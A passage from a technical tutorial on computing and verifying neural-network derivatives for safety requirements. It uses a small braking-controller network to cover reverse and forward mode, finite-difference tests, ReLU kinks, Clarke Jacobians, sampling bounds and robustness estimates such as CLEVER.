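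The fault depends on a bias as well as the weights. If 2b had a bias of −2 instead of −1.5, its pre-activation at B would be −0.3, so the neuron would be off. The derivatives at B would then be (1, −2), which meet all three requirements. A reviewer who looked only at the weights could not tell the two networks apart.

Listing paths works only for tiny networks. *NNVA* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to stand in for a slow simulation of yeast cells. The network has 35 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 800 and 500 ReLU neurons, and 400 outputs. About 410 million paths connect each input to each output. A backward pass adds them up with about 1.5 million multiplications by weights, because it combines the paths that meet at each neuron before moving to the next layer.

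### The same weights with tanh

The pre-activation of neuron 1a at A is 3.8. For ReLU, the activation derivative there is 1, as it is for any positive value. For tanh, it is 1 − tanh²(3.8), or about 0.002. The tanh neuron is saturated, meaning its activation function is so flat at this point that small changes in the pre-activation hardly affect the output.

If all four hidden neurons used tanh with the same weights and biases, the diagonals at A would be about (0.002, 0.915) for D₁ and (0.262, 0.060) for D₂. The backward pass would then give:

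- W₃D₂ ≈ (0.262, −0.120)
- W₃D₂W₂ ≈ (0.262, −0.503)
- W₃D₂W₂D₁ ≈ (0.0005, −0.460)
- J ≈ (−0.459, −0.461)

With ReLU, ∂y/∂x₁ at A is 2, and all of it comes through neuron 1a. With tanh, 1a contributes only about 0.001, and almost all of the derivative comes through neuron 1b, which is off in the ReLU network. Because 1b's contribution is negative, the tanh network fails R1 at A, where the ReLU network passes. The two networks have the same weights, so the weights alone don't determine even the sign of a derivative.

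Moon compares small networks at different inputs and finds the same effect. Where neurons saturate, the input has less influence on them, and a different group of neurons comes to dominate the result. A derivative close to zero can therefore mean that an input is irrelevant to the task, or only that the neurons it acts on are saturated at that point, in which case the derivative may be much larger at another input value. With many layers, the product of their slopes can shrink or grow much further.

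### Forward mode and the cost of each direction

Forward mode computes the same product from the input end. It starts with a column vector that has a 1 for one input and a 0 for the others, and multiplies it by W₁, then D₁, then W₂ and so on. For the closing speed at B, the column starts as (1, 0), becomes (2, 1) after the first layer and (1, 2) after the second, and ends as 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, the same result as reverse mode. Forward mode is useful for tracing a fault because each intermediate column shows how fast the neurons' values change with that input. Here the output of 2b rises at a rate of 2 as the closing speed increases, and W₃ multiplies that by −2.

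One forward-mode pass gives one column of the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of every output with respect to a single input. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) points out that a full Jacobian therefore takes as many passes as there are inputs. Reverse mode gives one row per pass, so it takes as many passes as there are outputs. The braking network needs one reverse pass or two forward passes.

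Blondel and Roulet estimate that either kind of pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once. Their rule of thumb is to use reverse mode if the network has fewer outputs than inputs, and forward mode otherwise. Most networks in safety checks have few outputs, so reverse mode is the usual choice. The yeast network is an exception. Hazarika and colleagues computed its derivatives by backpropagation, which takes 400 passes and about 580 million multiplications to cover all the outputs. Forward mode would take 35 passes and about 51 million multiplications. Reverse mode would still be better for the derivatives at a single output, because it would take one pass instead of 35.

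Their software is less suitable as a model for a safety check in another respect, because it squares each derivative. The −3 for the closing speed at B would become 9, which looks like a healthy response.

Reverse mode also needs more memory, because it has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Forward mode can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer. The extra memory hardly matters for the small networks that suit a derivative check, since even the yeast network has only 2,324 hidden neurons. For very deep networks, Blondel and Roulet describe checkpointing, which stores only some of the values and recomputes the others as needed. By their formulas, a chain of 64 layers would need 6 stored values instead of 64, but 192 layer evaluations instead of 63.

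The stored values are the same for every output, so the software runs the network forward once and repeats only the backward pass. PyTorch's `jacrev` runs the backward passes for all the outputs as one batch. Its forward-mode counterpart, `jacfwd`, can replace it without any other change to the code.

### Jacobian-vector products

Forward mode can start from any column vector v, not only one with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It then computes Jv, the rate at which the outputs change when the inputs move together in the proportions given by v. This is called a Jacobian-vector product, and it takes one pass however many inputs there are.

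It is useful for inputs that change together, such as the closing speed and the gap during braking. If they fall at the same rate on their scales from 0 to 1, then v = (−1, −1). At A, Jv = −2 + 1 = −1, so the network eases off the brakes. At C, Jv = −1 + 2 = 1, so it brakes harder. Both points meet R1 and R2, so the engineers would need a separate requirement for this situation. They could check it with one forward pass per test point.

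For the wildfire detector, v holds the rate at which each pixel changes with the number that generates the image. One pass then gives the output's derivative with respect to that number, without computing or storing the output's derivative with respect to each pixel.

The reverse-mode counterpart is the vector-Jacobian product. If r starts with a weight for each output instead of a single 1, the result is the gradient of the weighted sum of the outputs. For a classifier with two scores, starting r at (1, −1) gives the derivatives of the margin between them in one backward pass.

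Blondel and Roulet say that people rarely need the full Jacobian in practice. Whether a safety check needs it depends on the requirements. A condition on one output needs only one row, a condition on one input needs only one column, and a condition on one fixed combination needs only one product with a vector. The full Jacobian is needed for conditions on many outputs and many inputs at once, or on a quantity that combines all the entries, such as the largest row sum of absolute values. With a single output, the full Jacobian is one row, so a reviewer may as well compute all of it.

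### Convolution, residual connections and normalisation

Many networks contain layers that are not a full weight matrix followed by an activation function, but each of these layers still contributes a factor to the product.

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is a linear function, so its matrix takes the place of W. A filter with the weights a and b, sliding along three inputs, corresponds to the matrix [[a, b, 0], [0, a, b]], in which the same weights recur in every row. For images, these matrices are huge and consist mostly of zeros. If a filter of 3 by 3 weights maps a 32 by 32 pixel image to one of the same size, the matrix has over a million entries but at most nine different non-zero values. Software multiplies by such a matrix without constructing it. A max-pooling layer, which often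 follows, keeps only the largest value in each group. Each row of its matrix has a 1 in the position of the largest value in that group and zeros elsewhere, so the matrix depends on the input, as D does for a ReLU layer.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so that a block h turns s into s + h(s). Its Jacobian is I + Jₕ, where I is the identity matrix and Jₕ is the Jacobian of h. If a ReLU follows the addition, as it does in many versions, the factor becomes D(I + Jₕ). Suppose the braking network had a residual connection around its second hidden layer. The product would be

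J = W₃(I + D₂W₂)D₁W₁ = W₃D₁W₁ + W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

The second term is the old Jacobian, and the first comes from the shortcut. At B they are (−3, −6) and (0, −3), which add up to (−3, −9). The shortcut adds a new route to the output but leaves the faulty path through 1b and 2b in place.

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's value by subtracting a mean μ, dividing by a standard deviation σ, multiplying by a learned factor γ and adding a learned constant. All four numbers are fixed in a finished network, so the layer's derivative is a diagonal matrix with entries γ/σ. Software usually adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and the derivative should include it. With γ = 1.5 and σ = 0.3, any change passing through the neuron grows fivefold. A negative γ also reverses the sign of the change, and a reviewer who examined only the weight matrices would miss this.

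During training, however, batch normalisation calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, so the output for one example and its derivatives depend on the other examples in the batch. Dropout, which ignores randomly chosen neurons during training, causes a similar problem. Hazarika and colleagues leave it on when their network makes predictions, because the variation between runs indicates how uncertain a prediction is. Derivatives computed with dropout on would also vary from run to run. The network must therefore be in evaluation mode before a derivative check, with dropout off and the normalisation statistics fixed.

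Layer normalisation behaves the same way in training and in use, because it takes the mean and standard deviation over the values within a single example. But both numbers then depend on the input, so its matrix is not diagonal. For m values, before any learned rescaling, the entry in row i and column j is

(1/σ)(δᵢⱼ − 1/m − ŝᵢŝⱼ/m)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and ŝᵢ is the normalised value. Treating σ as a constant here, as one can with batch normalisation, would give the wrong derivatives.

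The product also includes any scaling that the software applies before the network. If the sensor reports the gap in metres and the software divides it by 100, the product gains a factor of 1/100 for that input. The derivative at B changes from −6 to −0.06 per metre, and the reviewer has to compare it with a limit of 0.05 per metre instead of 5.

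## Confirming that the software returns the right derivative

A program can apply the chain rule correctly and still return the wrong derivative, because it may differentiate a function other than the one that controls the brakes. The table lists five ways this happens. A quantised model is a copy that stores its numbers in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

| Mistake | Symptom | Test |
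|---|---|---|
| Scaling left out of the chain | All derivatives for one input are wrong by the same factor | Change the raw sensor reading and measure the change in the final command |
| Dropout or batch normalisation in training mode | The derivative changes between runs, or when the rest of the batch changes | Run the same input twice alone and once in a batch |
| Wrong output selected | Plausible derivatives that don't match changes in the command | Compare the value of the differentiated output with the command |
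| Non-differentiable preprocessing | Derivatives of exactly zero, or an error | Change the raw reading by several rounding steps |
| Quantised model deployed, original differentiated | The two models give slightly different outputs | Compare their outputs, then measure slopes on the deployed model |

Scaling errors are easy to make because the network's inputs have no units. If x₁ = 1 means 40 m/s, the derivative of 2 at A is 2/40 = 0.05 per m/s. Omitting the factor of 40 doesn't change the sign, so R1 gives the same result, but it invalidates any comparison with a limit stated per m/s. The sign is wrong if the software converts the gap to a closeness score, such as 1 minus the gap, and the reviewer differentiates with respect to that score. An offset doesn't appear in the derivative, but forgetting it makes the program evaluate the derivative at the wrong input.

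Some of these mistakes hide a fault. If dropout happens to switch off only neuron 2b at B, the path that causes the failure disappears and ∂y/∂x₁ becomes positive. Rounding both readings to the nearest 0.01 before they reach the network is worse. A rounding function is flat between its jumps, so automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule step by step, gives it a slope of zero. This makes every input-output derivative zero, which satisfies R1, R2 and R3.

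### The finite-difference test

The simplest independent test is to change an input slightly and measure how much the output changes. At B, raising x₁ from 0.95 to 0.96 changes y from 2.75 to 2.72, so the slope is −0.03 / 0.01 = −3, matching the result of the backward pass. The test uses only the network's outputs, so a mistake in the derivative code cannot affect it.

Most test software steps in both directions. PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), which documents the library's built-in test, uses this central difference with a step h:

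∂y/∂x ≈ (y(x + h) − y(x − h)) / 2h

The step has to be small because the slope may change within it, causing what is called truncation error. The rippled function from the first section, g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x), has a derivative of 3 at zero. Steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 give estimates of 1.91, 2.987 and 2.9999. For a smooth function, the truncation error is about h²M/6, where h is the step and M is the size of the third derivative, so a step ten times smaller reduces the error a hundredfold.

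The step can't be too small either, because the computer rounds each output to the nearest number it can store. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers between 2 and 4 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding can shift an output near 2.75 by up to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With h = 10⁻⁶, rounding the two outputs can shift the slope by up to 0.12. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same step gives a rounding error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

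The rounding error is at most about u|y|/h, where u is the relative error of one rounding: 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32 bits and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64 bits. Adding the two errors and minimising the sum gives the best step:

h = (3u|y| / M)^(1/3)

If |y| and M are both near 1, this step is about 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.000007 in 64-bit. A somewhat larger step is often better, because the estimate includes only the rounding of the final output, and errors also build up inside the network.

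ReLU networks are exactly linear between kinks, so there is no truncation error unless the step reaches a kink. At B, the nearest kink is 0.1 away in either input, so any shorter step gives −3, apart from rounding error.

In an earlier version of the test, PyTorch set the default step to 10⁻⁶ and chose its defaults for 64-bit numbers. Users who overlook this get false alarms. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a standard linear layer failed the test in 32 bits. The advice was to convert everything to 64 bits or raise the step to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

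The full test runs the network twice per input, which takes little compute for the networks in this kind of check. For larger networks, PyTorch has a fast mode that picks a random vector v for the outputs and a random vector u for the inputs, then compares the number vᵀJu computed both ways. If the two values differ, something is wrong, but the user has to run the full test to find out which derivative is responsible.

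The test only covers the function it receives. If a reviewer passes it the network alone, the scaling is missing from both sides of the comparison, so the two sides agree. The function should therefore start at the raw sensor readings and end at the command sent to the brakes.

A quantised or rounded pipeline also needs a larger step. If the software rounds the command to the nearest 0.02, a central difference with h = 0.01 can be wrong by up to 1, so the estimated slope at B could be anywhere between −4 and −2. With h = 0.05, the error is at most 0.2. The rounded command's exact derivative is zero almost everywhere, so for the deployed software the engineers need to restate R1 to R3 as limits on the change in y over a specified step.

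### Errors in the library

The derivative code of the major libraries also contains mistakes. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, built a tool that calls individual library functions with automatically generated inputs. It runs each function without differentiation and with different modes of differentiation, then compares the outputs and gradients. It found 173 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow. Developers confirmed 144, 107 of which concerned automatic differentiation. Some bugs only crash the program, which a reviewer would notice, but the dangerous ones return a wrong number without any warning.

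Reviewers can compute the Jacobian once in reverse mode and once in forward mode. The two results should agree to within rounding error. But agreement doesn't rule out an error common to both modes, and both usually use the same rule for the derivative at kinks.

### What happens at a kink

At the point (0.875, 0.875), neuron 1b has an output of 0.75, so the pre-activation of 2b is 2 × 0.75 − 1.5 = 0, exactly at the kink of its ReLU. ∂y/∂x₁ is 1 if the closing speed falls slightly, because 2b is then off, and −3 if it rises slightly, because 2b is then on. The network has no single derivative at the point itself, so the value the software returns depends on the slope it assigns to ReLU at zero, ReLU′(0).

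| Method | ∂y/∂x₁ | ∂y/∂x₂ | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic differentiation, ReLU′(0) = 0 | 1 | −2 | Pass | Pass |
| Automatic differentiation, ReLU′(0) = 0.5 | −1 | −4 | Fail | Pass |
| Automatic differentiation, ReLU′(0) = 1 | −3 | −6 | Fail | Fail |
| Central difference | −1 | −4 | Fail | Pass |

The network breaks R1 here. Raising the closing speed from 0.875 to 0.975 lowers y from 3.125 to 2.825. The usual setting, ReLU′(0) = 0, misses the violation. The central difference averages the two slopes and so matches neither.

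PyTorch's general rule for a function that is convex near the point is to use the smallest of the possible slopes, which for ReLU is 0. The rule suits training but has nothing to do with safety. The slope PyTorch returns also depends on how the programmer wrote the function. According to another forum thread, *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, PyTorch's function for the larger of two numbers returns a slope of 0.5 when they are equal. A programmer who codes ReLU as the maximum of z and 0 therefore gets the second row of the table instead of the first, although the network's outputs are identical.

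To find kinks, a reviewer can look for zeros among the stored pre-activations, or compare the differences (y(x + h) − y(x))/h and (y(x) − y(x − h))/h. At this point they are −3 and 1. A large gap that doesn't shrink with h indicates a kink.

### The Clarke Jacobian

Mathematicians replace the missing derivative with a set. The Clarke Jacobian at a point x contains every limit of ordinary Jacobians at points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Where the network is smooth, it contains only the ordinary Jacobian. At (0.875, 0.875) the limits are (1, −2) and (−3, −6), so the set is

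{(1 − 4t, −2 − 4t) : 0 ≤ t ≤ 1}

A requirement should hold for every member of the set. R1 fails because ∂y/∂x₁ is negative for t above 0.25, and R3 fails because ∂y/∂x₂ is below −5 for t above 0.75.

Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, warn that finding the range of slopes for each input separately and then joining the ranges does not produce the Clarke Jacobian. In the braking network, the separate ranges are −3 to 1 and −6 to −2. Joining them gives a rectangle that includes (−3, −2), a pair of slopes that the network never has. Suppose the closing speed rises and the gap shrinks, both at a rate of 1. Under the Clarke Jacobian, the braking increases at a rate of exactly 3 on either side of the kink, since (1 − 4t) − (−2 − 4t) = 3. Under the pair (−3, −2), the braking would fall at a rate of 1, so using the rectangle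 would cause a false alarm.

Joined ranges can also be too small, which is more dangerous. For example, at a = b = 0, the function max(0, min(a, b)) stays at zero if only one input moves, so each separate range contains only 0. But wherever both inputs are slightly positive, the function rises at a rate of 1 with the smaller input.

For a small network, a cautious alternative is to try both states, on and off, for every neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero. With k such neurons there are at most 2ᵏ combinations. The slopes they produce include all the limiting slopes, though some combinations may never occur. Laurel and colleagues' method bounds the Clarke Jacobian over a region instead of at one point.

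Automatic differentiation sometimes returns a value outside the set. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, use the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This function equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but a library that sets ReLU′(0) = 0 returns 0 at zero. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, gives a function with a real kink, 2 ReLU(x) − ⅓ ReLU(−x). Its slope is ⅓ to the left of zero and 2 to the right, and the library again returns 0 at zero. A requirement for a minimum response of 0.3 would therefore appear to fail there, although the function meets it everywhere.

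### How often kinks affect the result

In exact arithmetic, kinks hardly ever matter. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proves that automatic differentiation returns the true derivative at almost every input, whatever value the library uses for ReLU′(0). The exceptions have zero volume, just as a line drawn on a square has zero area. The proof covers functions made of smooth pieces with well-behaved boundaries, which include practically everything the libraries offer. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) surveys a related class of "tame" functions, for which similar results exist. This class includes ReLU, tanh, the logistic function and most other common activations.

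The library must also supply a usable slope for each basic operation, but Lee and colleagues found that TensorFlow and PyTorch give the square root an infinite slope at zero. For √(x · 0), which is zero for every x, the chain rule then multiplies zero by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). A program that raises an alarm when the derivative is below zero will miss this, because any less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. The program should instead raise an alarm unless the derivative is at least zero.

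Rounding in computer arithmetic can turn a value close to zero into exactly zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, noticed this effect when they trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits. Both copies started with the same weights and received the same data in the same order, but one used ReLU′(0) = 0 and the other used ReLU′(0) = 1. Their weights stayed identical until a pre-activation came out as exactly zero at step 65, and then diverged.

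They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer and compared the two settings on the same images:

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights with at least one affected batch of images | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Affected combinations of weights and batch | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Median difference in an affected batch, relative to the gradient's size | 117 | 25 | 0 |

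The 40% is the share of weight sets for which the effect turned up somewhere in the data. The second row is closer to the risk at a single test point, although its 32-bit figure looks too low. If 40% of the weight sets each had an affected batch in one pass over the dataset's 60,000 training images, at least 0.0006% of the combinations must have been affected. Either way, the effect is very rare, but it is large when it happens. Bertoin and colleagues measured derivatives with respect to the weights. The same zeros also affect derivatives with respect to the inputs, but the percentages may be different.

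Boustany extended the comparison to max pooling, where a kink occurs whenever two values tie for the largest. Such ties are common in images with areas of uniform colour. With 64-bit numbers, the choice of slope at a tie changed the results only by amounts close to the rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, some sets of weights gave large differences, and with 16-bit numbers, all of them did.

Lee, Park and Aiken proved that when the weights are machine numbers and every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation with respect to the weights is correct wherever that derivative exists. The share of weight settings where the derivative doesn't exist is at most the total number of kinks in the neurons' activation functions divided by the number of values a weight can take. For the braking network, with four ReLU neurons and 32-bit weights, this bound is about one in a billion. The proof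 assumes that the derivative is calculated without rounding, so it doesn't contradict the experiments.

This guarantee does not extend to input derivatives. If both neurons in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) have biases that happen to be zero, the output at x = 0 has a kink with respect to the biases, so the theorem does not guarantee an ordinary derivative there. The function is still smooth with respect to x, and the library's answer of 0 is still wrong.

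*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves that, with rounding included, for almost any choice of outputs and input gradients, some network produces exactly those outputs while automatic differentiation returns exactly those gradients, even if the gradients are zero at every input. Such networks are possible because rounding makes the result of a multiplication depend on its order. In 32 bits, multiplying 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ × 10³⁰ from left to right gives 0, because the first product is too small to store, but multiplying the last two factors first gives 10⁻³⁰. Park and colleagues construct these networks deliberately, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces them. But correct outputs are no evidence of correct derivatives, and a supplier could in principle deliver a network built to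 pass a derivative check. A finite-difference test would expose such a network because the test uses only the outputs.

Reviewers can also test the effect of ReLU′(0) by adapting a trick from Bertoin and colleagues. Coding ReLU as z + ReLU(−z) leaves its values unchanged but makes the library return a slope of 1 at zero. If the two versions give different derivatives, the test point is at a kink. If the derivatives agree, the point may still be at a kink. For example, both versions return a derivative of 0 at x = 0 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and has slopes of −1 and 1 on the two sides of zero.

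### Acceptance list

A reviewer can accept the derivative software if the developers show that:

1. The differentiated function runs from raw sensor readings to the final command, in evaluation mode, and its outputs match those of the deployed software.
2. The derivatives, in physical units, agree with central differences in 64-bit arithmetic at points across the region, for at least two step sizes.
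3. Forward and reverse mode agree to within rounding.
4. The software reproduces a known failure, such as the −3 at B.
5. The results list every test point where a pre-activation is zero or within rounding error of it, and give the slopes on both sides.
6. NaN and infinite values count as failures, and the developers can explain any derivative that is exactly zero.
7. If the deployed model is quantised, finite steps on that model meet the restated limits.

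## Checking derivatives at test points

Once the software passes these tests, a reviewer can use it to compute the Jacobian at many inputs and compare each Jacobian with the requirements. Each backward pass takes little compute, so a reviewer can check thousands or even millions of points for a small network. The results depend mainly on where the points lie.

### Choosing the points

The braking network breaks R1 and R3 wherever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.75. These inputs form a triangle in the corner where the approach is fast and the gap is large, and they take up 0.25²/2 = 3.125% of the region. The table compares five ways of choosing test points.

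| Points | Main use | Result on the braking network |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded test data | Faults in everyday use | Miss the fault if the recordings contain no fast approach at a large gap |
| Random points | Estimating how much of the region fails | 50 points all miss the fault about 20% of the time |
| Regular grid | Even coverage with few inputs | The centres of a 4 × 4 grid miss it, those of a 5 × 5 grid find it |
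| Corners and edges | Extreme combinations | The corner (1, 1) finds it |
| Rare conditions listed by engineers | Situations that data seldom contain | An obstacle at the limit of the sensor's range, approached at top speed, finds it |

The 4 × 4 grid misses the violation because its last centre, (0.875, 0.875), is at the kink. Software usually sets ReLU′(0) = 0, and with that value all 16 points pass.

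Checking every grid point or corner also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With ten values per input, a grid has 100 points for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. A region with 30 inputs has over a billion corners. The number of random points doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs, but random points rarely land where several inputs are extreme at once. If a fault occurs only when five inputs are all in the top tenth of their ranges, it occupies one part in 100,000 of the region.

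### Counting failures and inspecting the worst

The reviewer counts the failures of each requirement separately. Of 1,000 random points in the braking network's region, about 31 should fail R1, the same points should fail R3, and none should fail R2. The stored pre-activations would show that neuron 2b causes all of these failures, as it does the one at B.

The next step is to measure how much each failure matters. The derivative with respect to closing speed is −3 throughout the triangle, so its size doesn't identify the worst case. Instead, we can increase the closing speed until the failure ends and measure how far the braking falls. At a gap of 0.9, the braking falls by 0.45 as the closing speed rises from 0.85 to 1. At a gap of 1, it falls by 0.75, from 2.75 to 2, as the closing speed rises from 0.75 to 1, which is the largest drop in the region.

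### What a clean sample supports

If a share p of the inputs fails, the probability that n independent random points all miss the failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the braking network, p is 0.03125, so the chance of missing the fault is about 20% with 50 points and about 4% with 100.

A reviewer who doesn't know p can turn this around. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the failure share were larger than this, a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. After n clean points, the reviewer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure share is at most about 3/n. That is 3% for 100 points and 0.1% for 3,000.

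The 95% is how often the method is right over many uses. In the 4% of cases where all 100 points miss the braking network's fault, the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the failure share is 3% or less.

The rule applies only to the distribution that supplied the points. Suppose one recorded reading in 10,000 has x₁ + x₂ above 1.75. A sample of 3,000 readings would probably contain no failures, and it would correctly support a failure share of at most 0.1% among readings like these. But it could not be used to estimate the share of the region that fails, which is 3.125%, or the failure share on a road where fast approaches are common.

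The points must also be independent. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart on the same drive are nearly identical, so 3,000 of them are equivalent to far fewer independent points. If the engineers retrain the network until it passes on one set of points, they need a new set before they can use the rule again.

### Summary measures

Software often summarizes the derivatives at all the points in a few numbers. The table gives the exact values of these numbers for the braking network over the whole region. In the table, s is the derivative at one point.

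| Measure | Calculation | ∂y/∂x₁ | ∂y/∂x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of s | 1.38 | −1.63 |
| Mean absolute | average of \|s\| | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Root mean square | square root of the average of s² | 1.66 | 1.87 |
| Maximum absolute | largest \|s\| | 3 | 6 |
| Range | lowest and highest s | −3 to 2 | −6 to −1 |

All three averages look healthy. The maximum reveals the breach of R3, but only the range reveals the breach of R1.

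Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, treat the mean absolute value, the root mean square and the maximum as members of one family. Each has the form

(average of |s|^α)^(1/α)

with α equal to 1, 2 and infinity respectively. The result never falls as α rises, because a higher α gives more weight to the steepest points. A curve that starts low and then climbs indicates an input that matters only in a small part of the data.

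They demonstrate this on the formula X₁² + 2X₂ + 0.1∛X₃, using 50,000 random samples. By root mean square, X₃ appears almost irrelevant. But the slope of a cube root grows without limit near zero, and at some samples X₃ has by far the steepest slope. The formula implies that X₃'s slope exceeds the constant slope of X₂ only when X₃ is within about 0.002 of zero, as it is in roughly 0.17% of the samples. Fifty random points would all miss that range about 92% of the time. The largest sampled slope can't safely be used as a bound here, because a larger sample would usually contain a point closer to zero, where the slope is steeper. However, the output changes by only about 0.026 as X₃ crosses the whole range, so a steep slope can be harmless if the range it covers is narrow enough.

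### The NeuralSens package

The R package NeuralSens reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of each derivative. Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with ten hidden neurons, trained on simulated data in which the output is X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise. A third input, X₃, has no effect. The mean derivative was close to zero for both X₁ and X₃, even though X₁ has the largest influence. The true slope for X₁ is 2X₁, which is negative as often as it is positive, so the values cancel. The standard deviation distinguishes the two inputs, at about 2 for X₁ and 0.03 for X₃.

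The same thing happens with real data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. A warmer day raises demand in summer because people use air conditioning, but lowers it in winter because they need less heating. The package plots the derivative over time and against the input's value, and both plots show the change of sign. A reviewer would approve of this sign change here, but in a braking controller it would be a fault that the mean derivative could hide.

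They also trained 50 networks from different random starting weights for each of three sizes. Once the hidden layer was large enough for accurate predictions, the summary measures hardly varied. They conclude that the derivatives will be the same whatever the training conditions, provided the network predicts well enough. The experiment supports this for averages on one smooth function, but not for individual derivatives, which can be wrong even in an accurate network, as with the rippled function g from the first section.

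The package's manual, by Portela González, Muñoz San Roque and Pizarroso Gonzalo, defines an input's importance as the distribution of its derivatives over the training points, so reviewers must supply any other points themselves. According to *nn2poly* (2024), which presents another R package, NeuralSens doesn't support networks built in TensorFlow or torch. But NeuralSens can accept a list of weights, layer sizes and activation functions, which would be enough for the braking network.

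The acceptance tests for derivative software also apply to the NeuralSens package. The table of activation functions in the NeuralSens paper gives the slope of tanh as 1 − tanh z instead of 1 − tanh² z. At z = −2, the printed formula gives 1.96 and the correct one gives 0.07. This may only be a misprint. A finite-difference test would show whether the code has the same error.

### Derivative maps as explanations

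People also use derivatives to explain a network's answer. Software can colour each pixel of an image by the size of its derivative, so that the most influential pixels stand out. Hazarika and colleagues drew such a map for their yeast network as a ring, with the positions on the cell membrane around it and the inputs along its radius. For one set of input values, two inputs stood out as the most influential. When they lowered one of these by 0.05 and ran the network again, the prediction fell significantly. Running the network again was a sensible precaution because the map describes only the effects of very small changes.

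Explanation methods can disagree about the same network. In a network that Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues trained on California house prices, the derivatives ranked longitude and latitude highest. SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of inputs, ranked the number of bedrooms highest and gave location little weight.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test for such maps, which is to replace the trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Passing is weak evidence, since a meaningless pattern that depended on the weights would also change. A more basic limitation for safety checks is that a map shows where the network responds strongly but not whether the response is correct, and it usually omits the sign.

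### Searching for violations

A program can search for a fault instead of relying on random test points. It starts at an input, finds a direction that reduces the requirement's margin, takes a step that way and repeats. Hazarika and colleagues used this method to look for extreme outputs. They kept the trained weights fixed and adjusted the inputs to raise the predicted protein concentration, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference point. Several of the input settings they found also gave strong results in the original simulation.

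To search for a violation of R1, the program has to reduce ∂y/∂x₁, so it needs the derivative of ∂y/∂x₁. In a ReLU network, this second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks. A search starting at A would never move, because ∂y/∂x₁ is exactly 2 at every nearby point.

One remedy is to search on a smooth copy of the network. Replacing each ReLU with the softplus function log(1 + e^(10z))/10 smooths the kinks but barely changes the outputs. At A, the copy's ∂y/∂x₁ falls at a rate of about 0.45 as either input rises, which directs the search towards the faulty corner. The reviewer must confirm any violation found on the copy using the original network.

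Another remedy is to compare the outputs at two points a fixed distance apart. At a gap of 0.86, raising the closing speed from 0.72 to 0.92 increases y from 3.00 to 3.08, which is acceptable. But the second point is inside the faulty triangle, so the derivatives at the two points differ by (−4, −4). The increase therefore shrinks as the pair moves towards higher speeds and larger gaps. When the speed and gap are both raised by 0.05 at each point, y is 2.95 at the first point and only 2.63 at the second.

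That pair of outputs proves there is a fault, because anyone can run the network at the two inputs and see that the braking falls. A search that finds no fault is much weaker evidence that none exists. It may have stopped on a flat stretch, or at a point that is worse than its neighbours but not as bad as a fault elsewhere. Starting the search from many points reduces this risk but does not remove it.

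Earlier papers had given 1 as the Lipschitz constant of both the logistic function and softmax. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) proved that the exact values are ¼ and ½, so the slope never gets steeper than that. As a numerical check, they used a gradient search for the steepest slope, which showed that the slope does reach these values.

### CLEVER

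CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses sampled derivatives to estimate how far an input can move before a classifier changes its decision. If the margin between the winning class and a rival is 2, and it can't fall faster than 4 per unit of distance, the decision is safe within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. The margin is easy to compute, but the fastest rate at which it can fall, which is a local Lipschitz constant of the margin, is hard to find.

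Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate it as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points around the input and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest value, and repeat for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a definite upper end, to the 500 largest values.
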